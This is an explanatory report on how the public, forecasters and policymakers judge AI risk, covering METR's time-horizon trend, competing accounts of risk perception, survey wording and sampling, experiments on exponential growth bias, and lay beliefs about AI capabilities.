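# How people judge AI risk: by what systems can do now or by where capability is heading

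## Two ways to judge a risk that is growing

People can judge how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) is from two kinds of evidence: what current systems do and fail to do, and how fast those systems' abilities are growing. The two can support opposite conclusions. A technology that works poorly today can still be on course to become powerful within a few years, and people who wait until it works well have less time to prepare. Surveys, experiments and forecasting studies give some evidence about which kind the public, engineers and policymakers use. One hypothesis is that they judge AI by the abilities it has already shown, so their judgments lag behind its growth.

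Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer, tries to fix a software bug and fails. One observer is reassured, because a system that cannot do this seems unlikely to threaten anyone. Another takes little comfort from the failure, because agents have been getting better at tasks of this length. They now fail half the time, but if the trend of recent years holds, they will fail a third of the time in seven months, a fifth in fourteen months and a ninth in twenty-one.

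### Capability, trend line and time horizon

Demonstrated capability is what an AI system has publicly shown it can do. The trend line is measured capability over time, extended into the future. When growth is exponential, the most convenient summary of the trend line is its doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every seven months reaches 2 after seven months, 4 after fourteen and 32 after thirty-five. Someone who saw only the first doubling, and assumed the same amount would be added every seven months, would expect 6 after thirty-five months. Underestimating exponential growth in this way is common and is called exponential growth bias.

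The best-known trend line in AI comes from METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced its measure, the time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. They assembled 170 tasks, had skilled professionals attempt most of them against the clock, and ran AI agents on the same set. The shortest tasks take a person seconds (saying which of four files is a shell script). A middling one takes about an hour (writing a program to convert data from one format to another), and the hardest take a working day or more. For each agent they then fitted a curve, which can be written as

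odds of success = (h / t)^β

where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h the odds are even, which is what makes h the 50% horizon.

The second observer's schedule follows from this curve. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon at 80% success is four to six times shorter than the horizon at 50%. If it is four times shorter, β equals 1, and each doubling of h halves the odds of failure on a task of fixed length. If it is six times shorter, each doubling divides those odds by about 1.7. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives the same result as a waiting time, with agents reaching 80% success on a task two doubling times after they reach 50%. These calculations assume that β stays about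 the same from one model to the next.

From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. The estimate depends on the period and the tasks. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks, the doubling time was 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Over two years, those rates would multiply the horizon by roughly 13, 48 and 300, so two people who both judge AI by its trend line can still expect very different things.

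Both ways of judging can also be too slow. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra extended the trend from the best measured time horizon, about five hours, and got somewhat under 20 hours for the end of the year. She raised her median guess to 24 hours to allow for the chance that growth had sped up. Within weeks a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was measured at about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts much too conservative. The new measurement was very uncertain, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contained few tasks long enough to challenge such a model. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

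The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than any single model's horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift an individual model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way. Equal multiples of the time horizon also don't represent equal advances in capability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

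A time horizon is also an average over very uneven abilities. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A person who watches it attempt one task may therefore see reliable competence or reliable incompetence, and neither reveals much about the trend. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gives its main finding in its title. But according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update also showed that when models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the results useful.

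Finally, judging danger from a capability trend requires further beliefs about what capable systems would do, who would use them and how well safeguards would work. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) compared the METR chart to a Rorschach test, in which optimists see general intelligence close at hand and worriers see catastrophe, though the chart measures neither lost jobs nor the likelihood of an AI takeover. A person must also believe that the trend applies outside the test at all, which critics such as Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, dispute.

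### Three accounts of how people judge

There are three competing hypotheses about what changes people's judgments of AI risk. In the present-level account, people judge the risk by what they can see AI do now. In the trajectory account, they judge it by how capable they expect AI to become. In the event-and-cue account, they respond to news events and the statements of prominent people, whatever the level or trend of capability. The accounts make different predictions in four situations.

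| Situation | Present-level account | Trajectory account | Event-and-cue account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability rises smoothly | Worry rises as people notice new abilities | Worry moves little if people expected the rise | Worry stays flat unless the news picks it up |
| A company releases an impressive system | Worry rises and stays up | Worry rises only if the system beats expectations | Worry rises with the coverage, then fades |
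| An incident occurs | Worry rises if the incident reveals a new ability | Worry rises if people now expect faster progress or more danger | Worry jumps, then fades |
| People receive a forecast | Little changes | Worry moves in the direction of the forecast | The effect depends on who makes the forecast |

People who judge AI risk by where capability is heading can grow steadily more worried about the next decade without changing their view of AI. If progress matches their forecast, they learn nothing new, so they should give the same answer each year to a question about 2035. But a question about "the next ten years" covers a later period each time it is asked, and they expect AI to be more capable in that period.

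Most people presumably judge risk in a mixture of ways, and the accounts are best read as claims about which matters most. None of them describes a mistake as such. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise decision-makers to match the timing of action to the evidence that suits each field. They think employment policy can respond to job losses as they appear. For faster scenarios, they want contingency plans made in advance, with observable triggers for revisiting assumptions, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own. An official who follows this advice will appear to be waiting for demonstrated capability while planning from the trend. Sarma and colleagues also note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very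 different conclusions about timing and risk, so a lack of worry does not prove that a person has ignored the trend.

### Four judgments that surveys mix

"Risk judgment" covers at least four things: belief about what AI can do now, belief about what it will be able to do, worry, and support for policy. A person can have any of these without the next. Someone may expect very capable AI within five years and look forward to it. Someone who is worried may still oppose regulation because they distrust the government that would carry it out.

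Survey researchers have long drawn a related distinction between what people think, what they feel and what they do. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) applied it to 189 surveys from 2014 to 2023. About 88% of the questions concerned thoughts, including both knowledge and evaluations, while 4% concerned feelings and 7% behaviour. Their category for beliefs about AI's capabilities combines present and future abilities. That is reasonable for a catalogue, but the difference between beliefs about present abilities and beliefs about future ones is what separates the present-level account from the trajectory account.

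A single survey question can mix several of the four. In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, and 73% said very or somewhat concerned. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, interprets this as most Americans believing that such a risk exists. That may well be right, but the question asked how concerned people were and left them to supply their own forecast. Someone who puts the chance at 1% and finds that appalling gives the same answer as someone who puts it at 50%. If the figure rises next year, it won't show whether forecasts or feelings have changed.

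Suppose that in an experiment, a forecast of rapid progress raises people's expectations of AI but not their support for regulation. If the experiment measured only support, it would find no effect, which would seem to count against the trajectory account. But the forecast may have led people to expect a danger without making them want a law against it.

### Why polls alone cannot decide

If AI capability grows exponentially, plotting it against public worry over the years cannot show whether people judge risk by present capability or by expected future capability. If a quantity C has a constant doubling time T, its expected level a fixed period L later is C × 2^(L/T), which is today's level times a constant. The amount added each month is also a constant multiple of today's level. Present capability, the speed of its growth and its expected future level therefore follow curves of the same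 shape, and a series of polls that matches one matches the others equally well. If news coverage and public warnings multiply over the same years, the event-and-cue account will fit too. All three accounts could explain why, as Roser notes, Americans who told the Pew Research Center that AI made them more concerned than excited outnumbered those of the opposite view by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026.

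In principle, a change in the doubling time would let researchers tell the two ways of judging apart, provided that people noticed it. People respond to capability as they perceive it, and they may perceive a much flatter trend than the measured one. A respondent who looks ahead but extends the trend as a straight line will be hard to distinguish from one who never looks ahead.

Random assignment avoids this problem. A researcher randomly shows some respondents a forecast of fast progress and others a forecast of slow progress, then asks them all the same questions. AI's demonstrated capability on that day is the same for everyone, so it cannot explain a difference between the groups. Researchers can test the other accounts in the same way, by showing people a system succeeding or failing, or by keeping the wording of a forecast fixed and varying the name attached to it. But these experiments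 are unrealistic in that respondents read a text they would never have sought out and usually answer minutes later, so the results may be weak evidence about which effects last or what reaches people in ordinary life.

Interviewing the same people repeatedly provides some of the information that experiments lack. If concern rises by five percentage points between two polls of different people, 5% of people may have become worried, or 20% may have become worried while 15% stopped worrying. Only repeated interviews with the same people can distinguish these cases. They can also show whether the people whose views changed had heard about a new system, and whether their expectations rose before their worry did. However, some respondents drop out, and being asked about AI repeatedly may make the rest pay more attention to it.

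Even ordinary repeated polls were scarce until recently. In January 2025, Dreksler and colleagues knew of no long-running tracker of attitudes to AI in the United States. The fullest series they found was a monthly German survey of a thousand people between 2020 and 2024, which included questions on which tasks AI can perform.

### How wording and samples shift the answers

The answers a poll offers affect its results. When Pew offered a middle answer in 2026, 37% of respondents chose it, and only 9% said they were more excited than concerned. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, 34% said more good. The negative shares were almost the same, at 52% for Pew and 55% for Quinnipiac. The questions also differ in substance, so the middle option doesn't explain the whole gap in positive answers, but a reader who saw only those answers might overestimate how much public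 opinion differed between the polls. Dreksler and colleagues give a British example in which ignoring the middle answer makes the public seem more pessimistic than it is. In an official survey, 28% saw more risks than benefits in AI and 14% saw more benefits, but the largest group, 43%, thought the two were equal.

Pew also reports answers to differently worded questions as one trend. In 2021 it asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" after giving a short definition, while the later question says just "artificial intelligence (AI)". Roser points out the difference in a note. The definition alone is unlikely to explain a fivefold ratio, but it could explain a change of two or three percentage points.

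Survey results also depend on who answers. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, whereas anyone can sign up for an opt-in panel. Of the 112 AI surveys for which Dreksler and colleagues report a sampling method, 18% used probability samples and 43% recruited people online without quotas or adjustments. Roser gives an example from outside AI of how opt-in polls can mislead. In one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew put the same question to its probability panel, 3% did.

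Opt-in respondents are less of a problem in experiments. If a researcher assigns them to groups at random, careless or unusual people end up in both groups, and the comparison remains fair for that sample. It is less certain that the effect would be the same size in the whole population, especially if people who join online panels already know more about AI than other people do. An opt-in experiment can therefore be decent evidence that forecasts change how worried people are, even though it is poor evidence of how many people are worried.

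## Why people underestimate exponential growth

To judge AI by where it is heading, people have to extend a trend, and most people underestimate exponential growth. Psychologists have studied this error since the 1970s using number series and graphs, and economists later studied it using questions about savings and loans. The error is large, though some ways of presenting growth reduce it considerably. It is harder to say how much the error affects judgments about AI, because AI progress has no set growth rate.

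### The first experiments

In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published what seems to be the first experiment on exponential growth bias. Participants saw how a quantity such as pollution had grown over several years and made an intuitive forecast. A typical series in this research was 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, with each number about 2.7 times the one before. At that rate, the series reaches about 22,000 after another five years. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of participants estimated less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds estimated less than a tenth of it.

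The wrong answers followed a pattern. As Timmers and Wagenaar explain in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, a person who sees a quantity multiply by g each year continues it as if it multiplied by m × g^s. Here s is the share of the growth that the person takes into account, and m, usually 1 or a little more, reflects a general willingness to write down large numbers. For most participants, s was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. If m is 1, someone with an s of 0.20 continues the series above at 22% a year and forecasts about 400. Someone with an s of 0.04 forecasts about 180, not much more than the last number shown.

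When participants in Wagenaar and Timmers's *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* forecast one year at a time, they used the same multiplier at every step. They understood that the quantity multiplies but got the rate wrong, so their error was not the linear thinking that writers often describe. Wagenaar and Timmers took this as evidence that the error arises when people judge the growth in the data, before they extrapolate.

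In 1978 Wagenaar and Timmers gave 128 psychology students in Leiden series of three, five or seven numbers that covered the same range, for example 3, 20, 148 or 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148. More data made the students' forecasts worse. All were too low, but those based on three numbers were about three times as high as those based on seven. Wagenaar and Timmers had predicted this, on the theory that people estimate growth from the gaps between neighbouring numbers, which shrink as more numbers fill the range. A rival theory, that people fit a simple curve through the points, predicted the opposite. Seeing fewer numbers made the students readier to write down a large number, but no more sensitive to the growth rate.

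If people follow AI in the same way, they may expect less after many small updates than after two big releases that add up to the same progress.

### Two formulas for the error

Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, brought the bias into economics with a simpler formula. If an amount P grows at a rate i for t periods, then

true value = P(1 + i)^t

perceived value = P(1 + i)^((1 − θ)t)

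where θ is the size of the bias. At θ = 0 the person is right, and at θ = 1 the person expects no growth at all. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, point out that this is a special case of the 1975 model, the one in which m is 1. The perceived doubling time is the true doubling time divided by 1 − θ, so at θ = 0.5 a person takes a doubling time of seven months for one of fourteen.

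Stango and Zinman found that households more prone to underestimating exponential growth borrow more and save less than otherwise similar households.

Levy and Tasoff (2012), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, proposed an alternative formula that mixes compound with simple growth:

perceived value = P[(1 + αi)^t + (1 − α)it]

A person with this bias estimates growth as though a share α of the interest earned further interest. At α = 1 the estimate is correct, and at α = 0 the person expects growth in a straight line. For example, $1 at 9% compounded annually grows to $2.37 in ten years, but a person with α = 0 would expect $1.90.

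The two formulas make different predictions for a single period and for shrinking amounts. After a single period there is nothing to compound, so Levy and Tasoff's formula predicts no error, while the θ formula predicts one. In the journal version of Levy and Tasoff's paper, three-quarters of participants got a single period exactly right. For shrinking amounts, consider something that loses 10% of its value a year, which is worth 59% of the original after five years. A person who subtracts the same amount every year expects 50%, which is too low, and participants' answers were also too low. The θ formula implies an answer that is too high.

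These participants were 569 American adults from a nationally representative panel. They had a week to answer, earned up to 80 cents a question for accuracy, and could use a calculator or ask a friend. Even so, 33% had an α of zero, meaning they ignored compounding, and only 4% were fully accurate. The median α was 0.53, and α was unrelated to age or education. People may be even more likely to assume linear growth when they think about their own savings. In *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), a majority of participants expected savings to grow linearly over 40 years.

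In Levy and Tasoff's formula, people also underestimate growth more when the rate is given for a shorter period, because there is more compounding to neglect. They note that a British payday lender advertised its loans as costing 1% a day, which sounds modest, though a debt that compounds at that rate grows about 38-fold in a year. The same would apply to descriptions of AI progress. Suppose that time horizons double every seven months, and so grow by a factor of 32 over 35 months. A person who ignores compounding completely would expect a factor of 4.6 if they heard "10.4% a month", 6 if they heard "doubles every seven months", and 7.7 if they heard "228% a year".

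The 2012 version of the paper includes an experiment on whether people correct the error once they see growth happen. Levy and Tasoff had 82 people decide how much to spend in each of several periods. In the hardest rounds, all the income arrived at the end, so participants had to borrow, and their debts compounded. Some participants fixed their whole plan at the start, while others saw their balance after each period and could adjust. Those who saw their balance cut their spending when their debts grew faster than they expected, but 68% still went bankrupt, compared with 74% of those who had fixed their plan. Most had borrowed too much before they noticed the problem. Levy and Tasoff also found no sign that participants learned from one round to the next.

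### A dollar growing at 50% a year

In *Unaware or Unaccepting*, a dissertation on human biases and AI, Meikle (2018) measured how people's underestimation of growth changes with the growth rate and the time span. In the third of its six studies, 455 Americans on an online work platform imagined putting $1 in a bank at a yearly return of 10%, 25%, 50%, 100%, 250% or 500%. Each person considered one rate and guessed the balance after 20 and 40 years, without calculating. At 10%, 61% of participants guessed too low for year 20 and 79% for year 40. At 50%, the shares were 98% and 100%, and at the higher rates they stayed between 92% and 99%.

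The size of the error is clearest in the 50% group. Meikle reports the median distance between the guesses and the true value. Since almost everyone in this group guessed too low, subtracting that distance from the true value gives roughly the median guess. After 20 years the true value is about $3,325 and the median error was $3,285, so the median guess was near $40. Solving 1.5^((1 − θ) × 20) = 40 gives a θ of about 0.54. Meikle did not estimate θ or α, and the values in the table are calculated from his median errors.

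| $1 at 50% a year | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| True value | $3,325 | $11,057,332 |
| Value with simple interest only | $11 | $21 |
| Median guess | about $40 | about $135 |
| Implied θ | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Implied α | 0.39 | 0.25 |

Neither θ nor α stays constant. Between year 20 and year 40, the true value grows 3,325-fold, while the median guess slightly more than triples. Part of the rise in θ comes from the formula itself. Someone who ignores compounding makes the same mistake every time, but their θ is 0.26 at 9% growth over ten years, 0.70 at 50% over 20 years and 0.81 at 50% over 40 years. A θ from one experiment is therefore a poor guide to the error at another growth rate or over another time span.

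Meikle concluded that people become less accurate as growth rates and time spans increase. The dollar errors are weak evidence for this, because they would grow even if everyone always guessed 10% too low. The median guesses are better evidence, because they fell from about 1% of the true value for year 20 to about a thousandth of 1% for year 40.

### Which remedies work

People underestimate exponential growth much less when they are given a doubling time instead of a percentage. In March 2020, Schonger and Sele asked 227 university students in Switzerland, none of them studying mathematics or closely related sciences, to forecast the spread of a disease that had infected 974 people. One group read that infections grew by 26% a day, and the other read that they doubled every three days, which is almost the same rate. After 30 days, the true number is about a million. The median guess was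 15,000 in the percentage group and 256,000 in the doubling-time group, and 90% of the first group guessed too low, compared with 67% of the second. These medians imply that θ, the degree of underestimation, fell from 0.61 to 0.20. When growth was slower, at 9% a day or a doubling every eight days, the median guess was 5,000 with the percentage and 15,000 with the doubling time, slightly above the true value of 13,000.

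Doubling times probably help because they make the arithmetic easier. Thirty days contain ten doublings, which people can work through in their heads, but hardly anyone can multiply by 1.26 thirty times. Levy and Tasoff's formula does not explain the gain, because someone who ignores compounding would guess similar numbers either way, about 8,600 from the percentage and 10,700 from the doubling time. The gain is encouraging for how people judge AI progress, since METR summarises its trend as a doubling time.

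Knowing about the bias helps much less. In the percentage group, 83% of students thought that most other participants had guessed too low, yet 90% guessed too low themselves. Levy and Tasoff (2017) found in *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence* that participants were overconfident both in their answers to questions about exponential growth and in their ability to solve them with a spreadsheet, so they wanted too little help.

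Another remedy is to show the inverse of the quantity, such as the land available per person instead of the number of people. Timmers and Wagenaar showed 35 students in Utrecht series that fell over five years and asked some of them for the value five years later. The median student took into account between 54% and 65% of the growth rate, compared with about 20% for rising series. The best quarter of students were close to correct, but the weakest quarter hardly improved. Timmers and Wagenaar argue that falling series are easier because most of the change has already happened in the part people see, and the answer has to lie between the last number and zero.

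As an AI agent's time horizon grows, its failure rate on tasks of a fixed length falls. People may find it easier to extrapolate the falling failure rates than the rising time horizons.

Graphs don't reliably help people estimate exponential growth. Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants did worse with graphs than with numbers, and Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar found in *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures* (2020) that showing past data as raw numbers instead of a graph reduced the bias. Levy and Tasoff gave 185 of their participants a graph of $100 growing at the relevant interest rate, over any time span they chose. The graph had no effect, although it contained most of what they needed to answer the questions.

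The scale of a graph also affects how much people underestimate exponential growth. On a linear axis, where equal distances stand for equal amounts, exponential growth curves upward. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, it is a straight line. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people each made forecasts from 20 graphs. They underestimated most when the axis was linear and the epidemic in the graph was already advanced, but their forecasts could be close to correct with a logarithmic axis. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and also found less bias with a logarithmic axis, probably because participants could extend straight lines accurately.

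Melnik-Leroy and colleagues found that people make more mistakes when describing what a logarithmic graph shows, but predict future growth less accurately from linear ones, according to the journal editorial *Highlights in psychology*. A person could extend the line on a logarithmic chart of AI progress correctly and still not realise how large the increase is. A short mathematics lesson reduced both problems in the same experiment. Ciccione and colleagues also found less bias among people who knew more mathematics, but general education made no difference in Levy and Tasoff's sample.

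### From bank accounts to AI

Meikle's participants knew the interest rate, and Wagenaar's had a clean series of numbers. People who follow AI through the news have neither. They may try a chatbot now and then, hear about a new model and notice that it is better than the last. Wagenaar and Timmers traced the error to this step of inferring growth from evidence, and Ciccione and colleagues found that noisy data make the bias worse. So people might underestimate AI's growth by even more than they underestimate a bank balance. Or they might not estimate its growth at all, in which case exponential growth bias wouldn't apply and the present-level account would describe them better.

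AI capability also lacks the natural units that money and infections have. METR's time horizon doubles every few months, but if we count doublings instead, capability rises by the same amount in each period. Someone who senses AI improving in equal steps, and expects this to continue, may predict the number of doublings correctly but be badly wrong about time horizons. It isn't obvious which scale people have in mind, though Fithian's finding that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI is one reason to doubt that it is task length. It also isn't obvious which scale matters for risk, so someone whose forecast looks biased on METR's chart could still judge the danger sensibly.

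People in the experiments had no reason to expect growth to slow. Wagenaar and Timmers told their students to suppose that nothing would hold the process back, and Meikle's imaginary bank paid the same return every year. AI progress could slow, as many things that grow exponentially for a while later level off. Someone who forecasts a time horizon far below the trend line may have misjudged exponential growth or may expect progress to slow, and researchers can't tell which from the forecast alone. They could find out by asking people to assume that the trend continues.

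The size of the error also depends on the time span. METR's doubling time of 196 days amounts to growth of about 260% a year, close to Meikle's 250% condition, in which 99% of participants guessed too low. But Meikle asked about 20 and 40 years, while many decisions about AI depend on the next few years. Over two doublings, a person who adds the same amount each time expects growth by a factor of 3 instead of 4, and uncertainty about the trend itself could easily be larger than that error. Over five doublings, the same person's forecast is too low by a factor of more than five. The bias should therefore have little effect on forecasts for next year but a large one on forecasts for the next decade.

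Meikle expected exponential growth bias to make laypeople predict later dates for advanced AI than experts do, but a separate study in the dissertation did not find this difference. That counts against the idea that the bias people show about bank accounts simply carries over to AI, though experts may share the bias.

A more direct test would show people METR's measurements up to a certain date and ask them to estimate the time horizon two or three years later if the trend continues. Some participants would see a linear axis, some a logarithmic one, and some only the doubling time in words. Researchers could also ask how worried participants are, to find out whether those who extend the trend correctly are more worried.

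If the bias does carry over, some people who look ahead will still be surprised repeatedly. Someone with a θ of 0.54 mistakes a doubling time of seven months for one of about fifteen, and expects time horizons to grow fivefold over a period in which they grow 32-fold. Each new model then exceeds their expectations, and their worry rises with every release, just as it would if they judged AI only by what it can do now. Levy and Tasoff's borrowers similarly planned ahead and revised their plans when their debts grew faster than expected, but most still went bankrupt.

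## What laypeople think AI can do, and what they infer from its mistakes

A new AI system can only surprise people who notice it. Most people learn what AI can do from news stories, friends and trying chatbots themselves, and their impressions can differ a good deal from what AI has been shown to do. This matters most for the present-level account, which holds that how much people worry depends on the abilities they can see.

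### Late about the present, early about the future

In September 2017, Meikle asked 213 Americans when computers or robots would be able to do each of twelve tasks, or when they had first done so. Computers had clearly done four of them already: beating people in an image-matching contest (2015), identifying types of cancer in patients (2016), beating professional poker players (2017), and checking legal documents for errors (2017). The median answer was 2030 for the cancer task and 2020 for the other three. Between 5% and 15% of participants said "never", depending on the task.

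This lag is smaller than it sounds. The poker victory was only months old, and the median answer of 2020 was three years away. Meikle attributes the answers to exponential growth bias, but someone who had missed the news would have given the same answers, whatever they thought about the speed of progress. A participant who took the cancer question to mean reliable diagnosis in ordinary hospitals could also sensibly have said 2030.

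Computers had arguably already done another four tasks, such as translating as well as a person according to 100 random judges. The median predicted year was 2025 for translation and 2030 for writing music, news articles and computer programs. Participants answered "never" 29% of the time for news articles and 15% of the time for programs. No computer at the time could do the last four tasks. Participants expected one to host a game show by 2030 and to organise a fundraiser by 2050, but most thought that none would ever write a blockbuster screenplay or found a religion. Hosting a game show got the same median year as identifying cancer, which computers had already done. Participants may have had little information about what machines had done and guessed from how hard or how human each task sounded.

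Laypeople in Meikle's second study expected human-level AI sooner than experts did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they simply underestimated AI. Meikle gave 388 people one of two questions that other researchers had earlier put to experts. The first was about an AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Laypeople thought this as likely as not by 2040 and 90% likely by 2055, while the experts' medians were 2045 and 2075. The second was about a computer passing an hour-long Turing test, in which it has to pass for a person in a typed conversation. Laypeople thought this as likely as not by 2030, and experts by 2040.

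The comparison is rough. The experts answered between 2009 and 2013, so the laypeople had four to eight more years of progress to go on. Meikle did not have the experts' individual answers and so could not test whether the differences were larger than chance would produce. But the laypeople's earlier dates are more striking because the 21 experts who answered the Turing test question were all attending a conference on artificial general intelligence, whose attendees probably expect it sooner than most AI researchers do.

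In a pilot study, 100 laypeople were asked when self-driving cars would drive 90% of the miles in the United States, and their median answer was 2055. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the leading AI textbook, told Meikle 2025 or 2030, and described himself as more pessimistic than most experts. Meikle took the gap as a sign that laypeople would be surprised. But 2025 has passed with self-driving cars nowhere near that share, and the laypeople's estimate may turn out to be closer than Russell's.

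The public underestimated what AI had already done. They also expected human-level AI sooner than the experts did, and self-driving cars later, perhaps rightly in the case of cars. These beliefs may well have different sources. People learn about a poker program from the news, if at all, whereas films and warnings from famous people have made the idea of human-level AI widely familiar. If so, laypeople don't make forecasts by estimating what AI can do now and adding growth, and correcting that estimate need not change their forecasts.

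### Who expects human-level AI, and who fears it

A more recent survey found much less confidence that human-level AI will arrive. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a survey run between June and October 2024 and answered by 1,026 Swedes, a quarter of the random sample invited. Only 28% thought AI would lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans, and they generally expected this to take more than 20 years. Far more (83%) expected AI to lead to major medical breakthroughs, typically within six to ten years.

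The two surveys differ too much to show that people became more sceptical between 2017 and 2024. Meikle asked by what year human-level AI would exist, which invites a date, while the Swedish survey first asked whether it would happen. Meikle's definition covered most professions, and the Swedish one covered all types of jobs. The samples also came from different countries, and one consisted of people who do small online tasks for money.

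More Swedes expected superintelligent machines beyond human control (34%) than expected machines that could do every human job (28%), so at least some expected the first without the second. These views can be consistent, since a machine could be very dangerous and still be unable to nurse a patient or mend a pipe. But these people don't seem to be inferring danger from expected capability, the way the trajectory account says people do.

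Fors Connolly and colleagues also sorted the respondents into three groups by their answers. Optimists made up 47% of the sample. Nearly all of them expected medical breakthroughs, and only 11% expected uncontrollable superintelligence. Another 42% were ambivalent. Of these, 81% expected medical breakthroughs and 65% expected uncontrollable superintelligence. The remaining 11% were sceptics, who expected few effects of any kind. Only a third of them expected medical breakthroughs, and 8% expected mass unemployment.

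Among respondents who are calm about AI, optimists outnumber sceptics, who think AI is weak, by four to one. The optimists expect AI to achieve a great deal, at least in medicine, and do not expect it to go badly. Doubt about AI's abilities is therefore not the main reason people are calm, and making the optimists more impressed by AI would not obviously make them more worried.

### Accepting the growth rate and resisting the conclusion

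People may also resist a forecast because they dislike what it predicts, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. In the University of Kansas's *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds* (2024), Meikle gives the example of someone with a 40% lifetime chance of cancer who feels healthy, doesn't want cancer, and puts the chance at 20%. He thinks people likewise don't want machines to be smarter than humans, so they conclude that it won't happen.

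Meikle's fourth study tested this on 802 people. Each first chose how human intelligence compares with that of computers, from a million times greater to a million times smaller, and then how fast computers improve, from 1% to 250% a year. The survey software calculated what these answers implied after 50 years. Someone who thought humans were a thousand times more intelligent, and that computers improve by 50% a year, was told that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. Participants then rated their agreement with the result from 1 to 7. A second group did the same for chimpanzees instead of humans, on the theory that people wouldn't mind computers being more intelligent than chimpanzees.

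In the fifth study, 639 people rated four predictions, such as that by 2060 computers or robots will be capable of most tasks that humans can do today. One group read only the predictions. A second group also read a pleasant consequence, such as freedom for people to pursue their passions, and a third read an unpleasant one, such as mass unemployment. In the sixth study, some of the 909 participants read that computers would help humans in more and more jobs, and the rest read that computers would replace them. Each group then rated a prediction that this would spread to essentially all jobs, with prosperity in the first case and poverty in the second.

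| Comparison | Agreement, less threatening version | Agreement, more threatening version | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees or humans, all participants | 4.54 | 4.29 | 0.16 |
| Chimpanzees or humans, those who chose growth of 50% or more | 4.89 | 4.31 | 0.36 |
| Prediction alone or with a bad consequence | 4.16 | 3.66 | 0.39 |
| Computers help or replace workers | 4.09 | 3.48 | 0.34 |

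The effect size d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual answers. Meikle reports d for the last two comparisons, and the first two values are calculated from his means and standard deviations. All four effects are small. A d of 0.39 means that if we picked one person at random from those who read the prediction alone and one from those who read the bad consequence, there is about a 61% chance that the first would agree more. With no effect, the chance would be 50%. In the chimpanzee study as a whole, it is about 54%.

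Participants did not flatly reject the unwelcome conclusions either. Those who learned how far computers would overtake humans gave an average rating of 4.29, slightly on the agreeing side of the midpoint. The chimpanzee comparison is also flawed because many people presumably think chimpanzees are less intelligent than humans, and so would find it easier to believe that computers will far surpass chimpanzees, whatever they wish were true. And those who chose growth of 1% a year, with humans starting a thousand times ahead, would have learned that humans would still be about 600 times ahead after 50 years, which is hardly threatening. The larger effect among people who chose high growth rates fits Meikle's theory, but he selected that group by an answer they gave after he had assigned them to the human or chimpanzee condition, so the people in the two conditions may have differed in other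 ways.

The fifth study is better evidence, because adding a pleasant consequence to the prediction left agreement almost unchanged (4.15, against 4.16 for the prediction alone), while adding an unpleasant one reduced it. But the unpleasant versions added claims that people could doubt for reasons other than their unpleasantness. One predicted that the law would forbid humans to drive, and another that computers would govern humans. Someone can believe that computers will be far more capable than people by 2080 and still expect people to keep computers out of government. Low agreement with such a statement may reflect confidence in institutions rather than doubt about AI's abilities.

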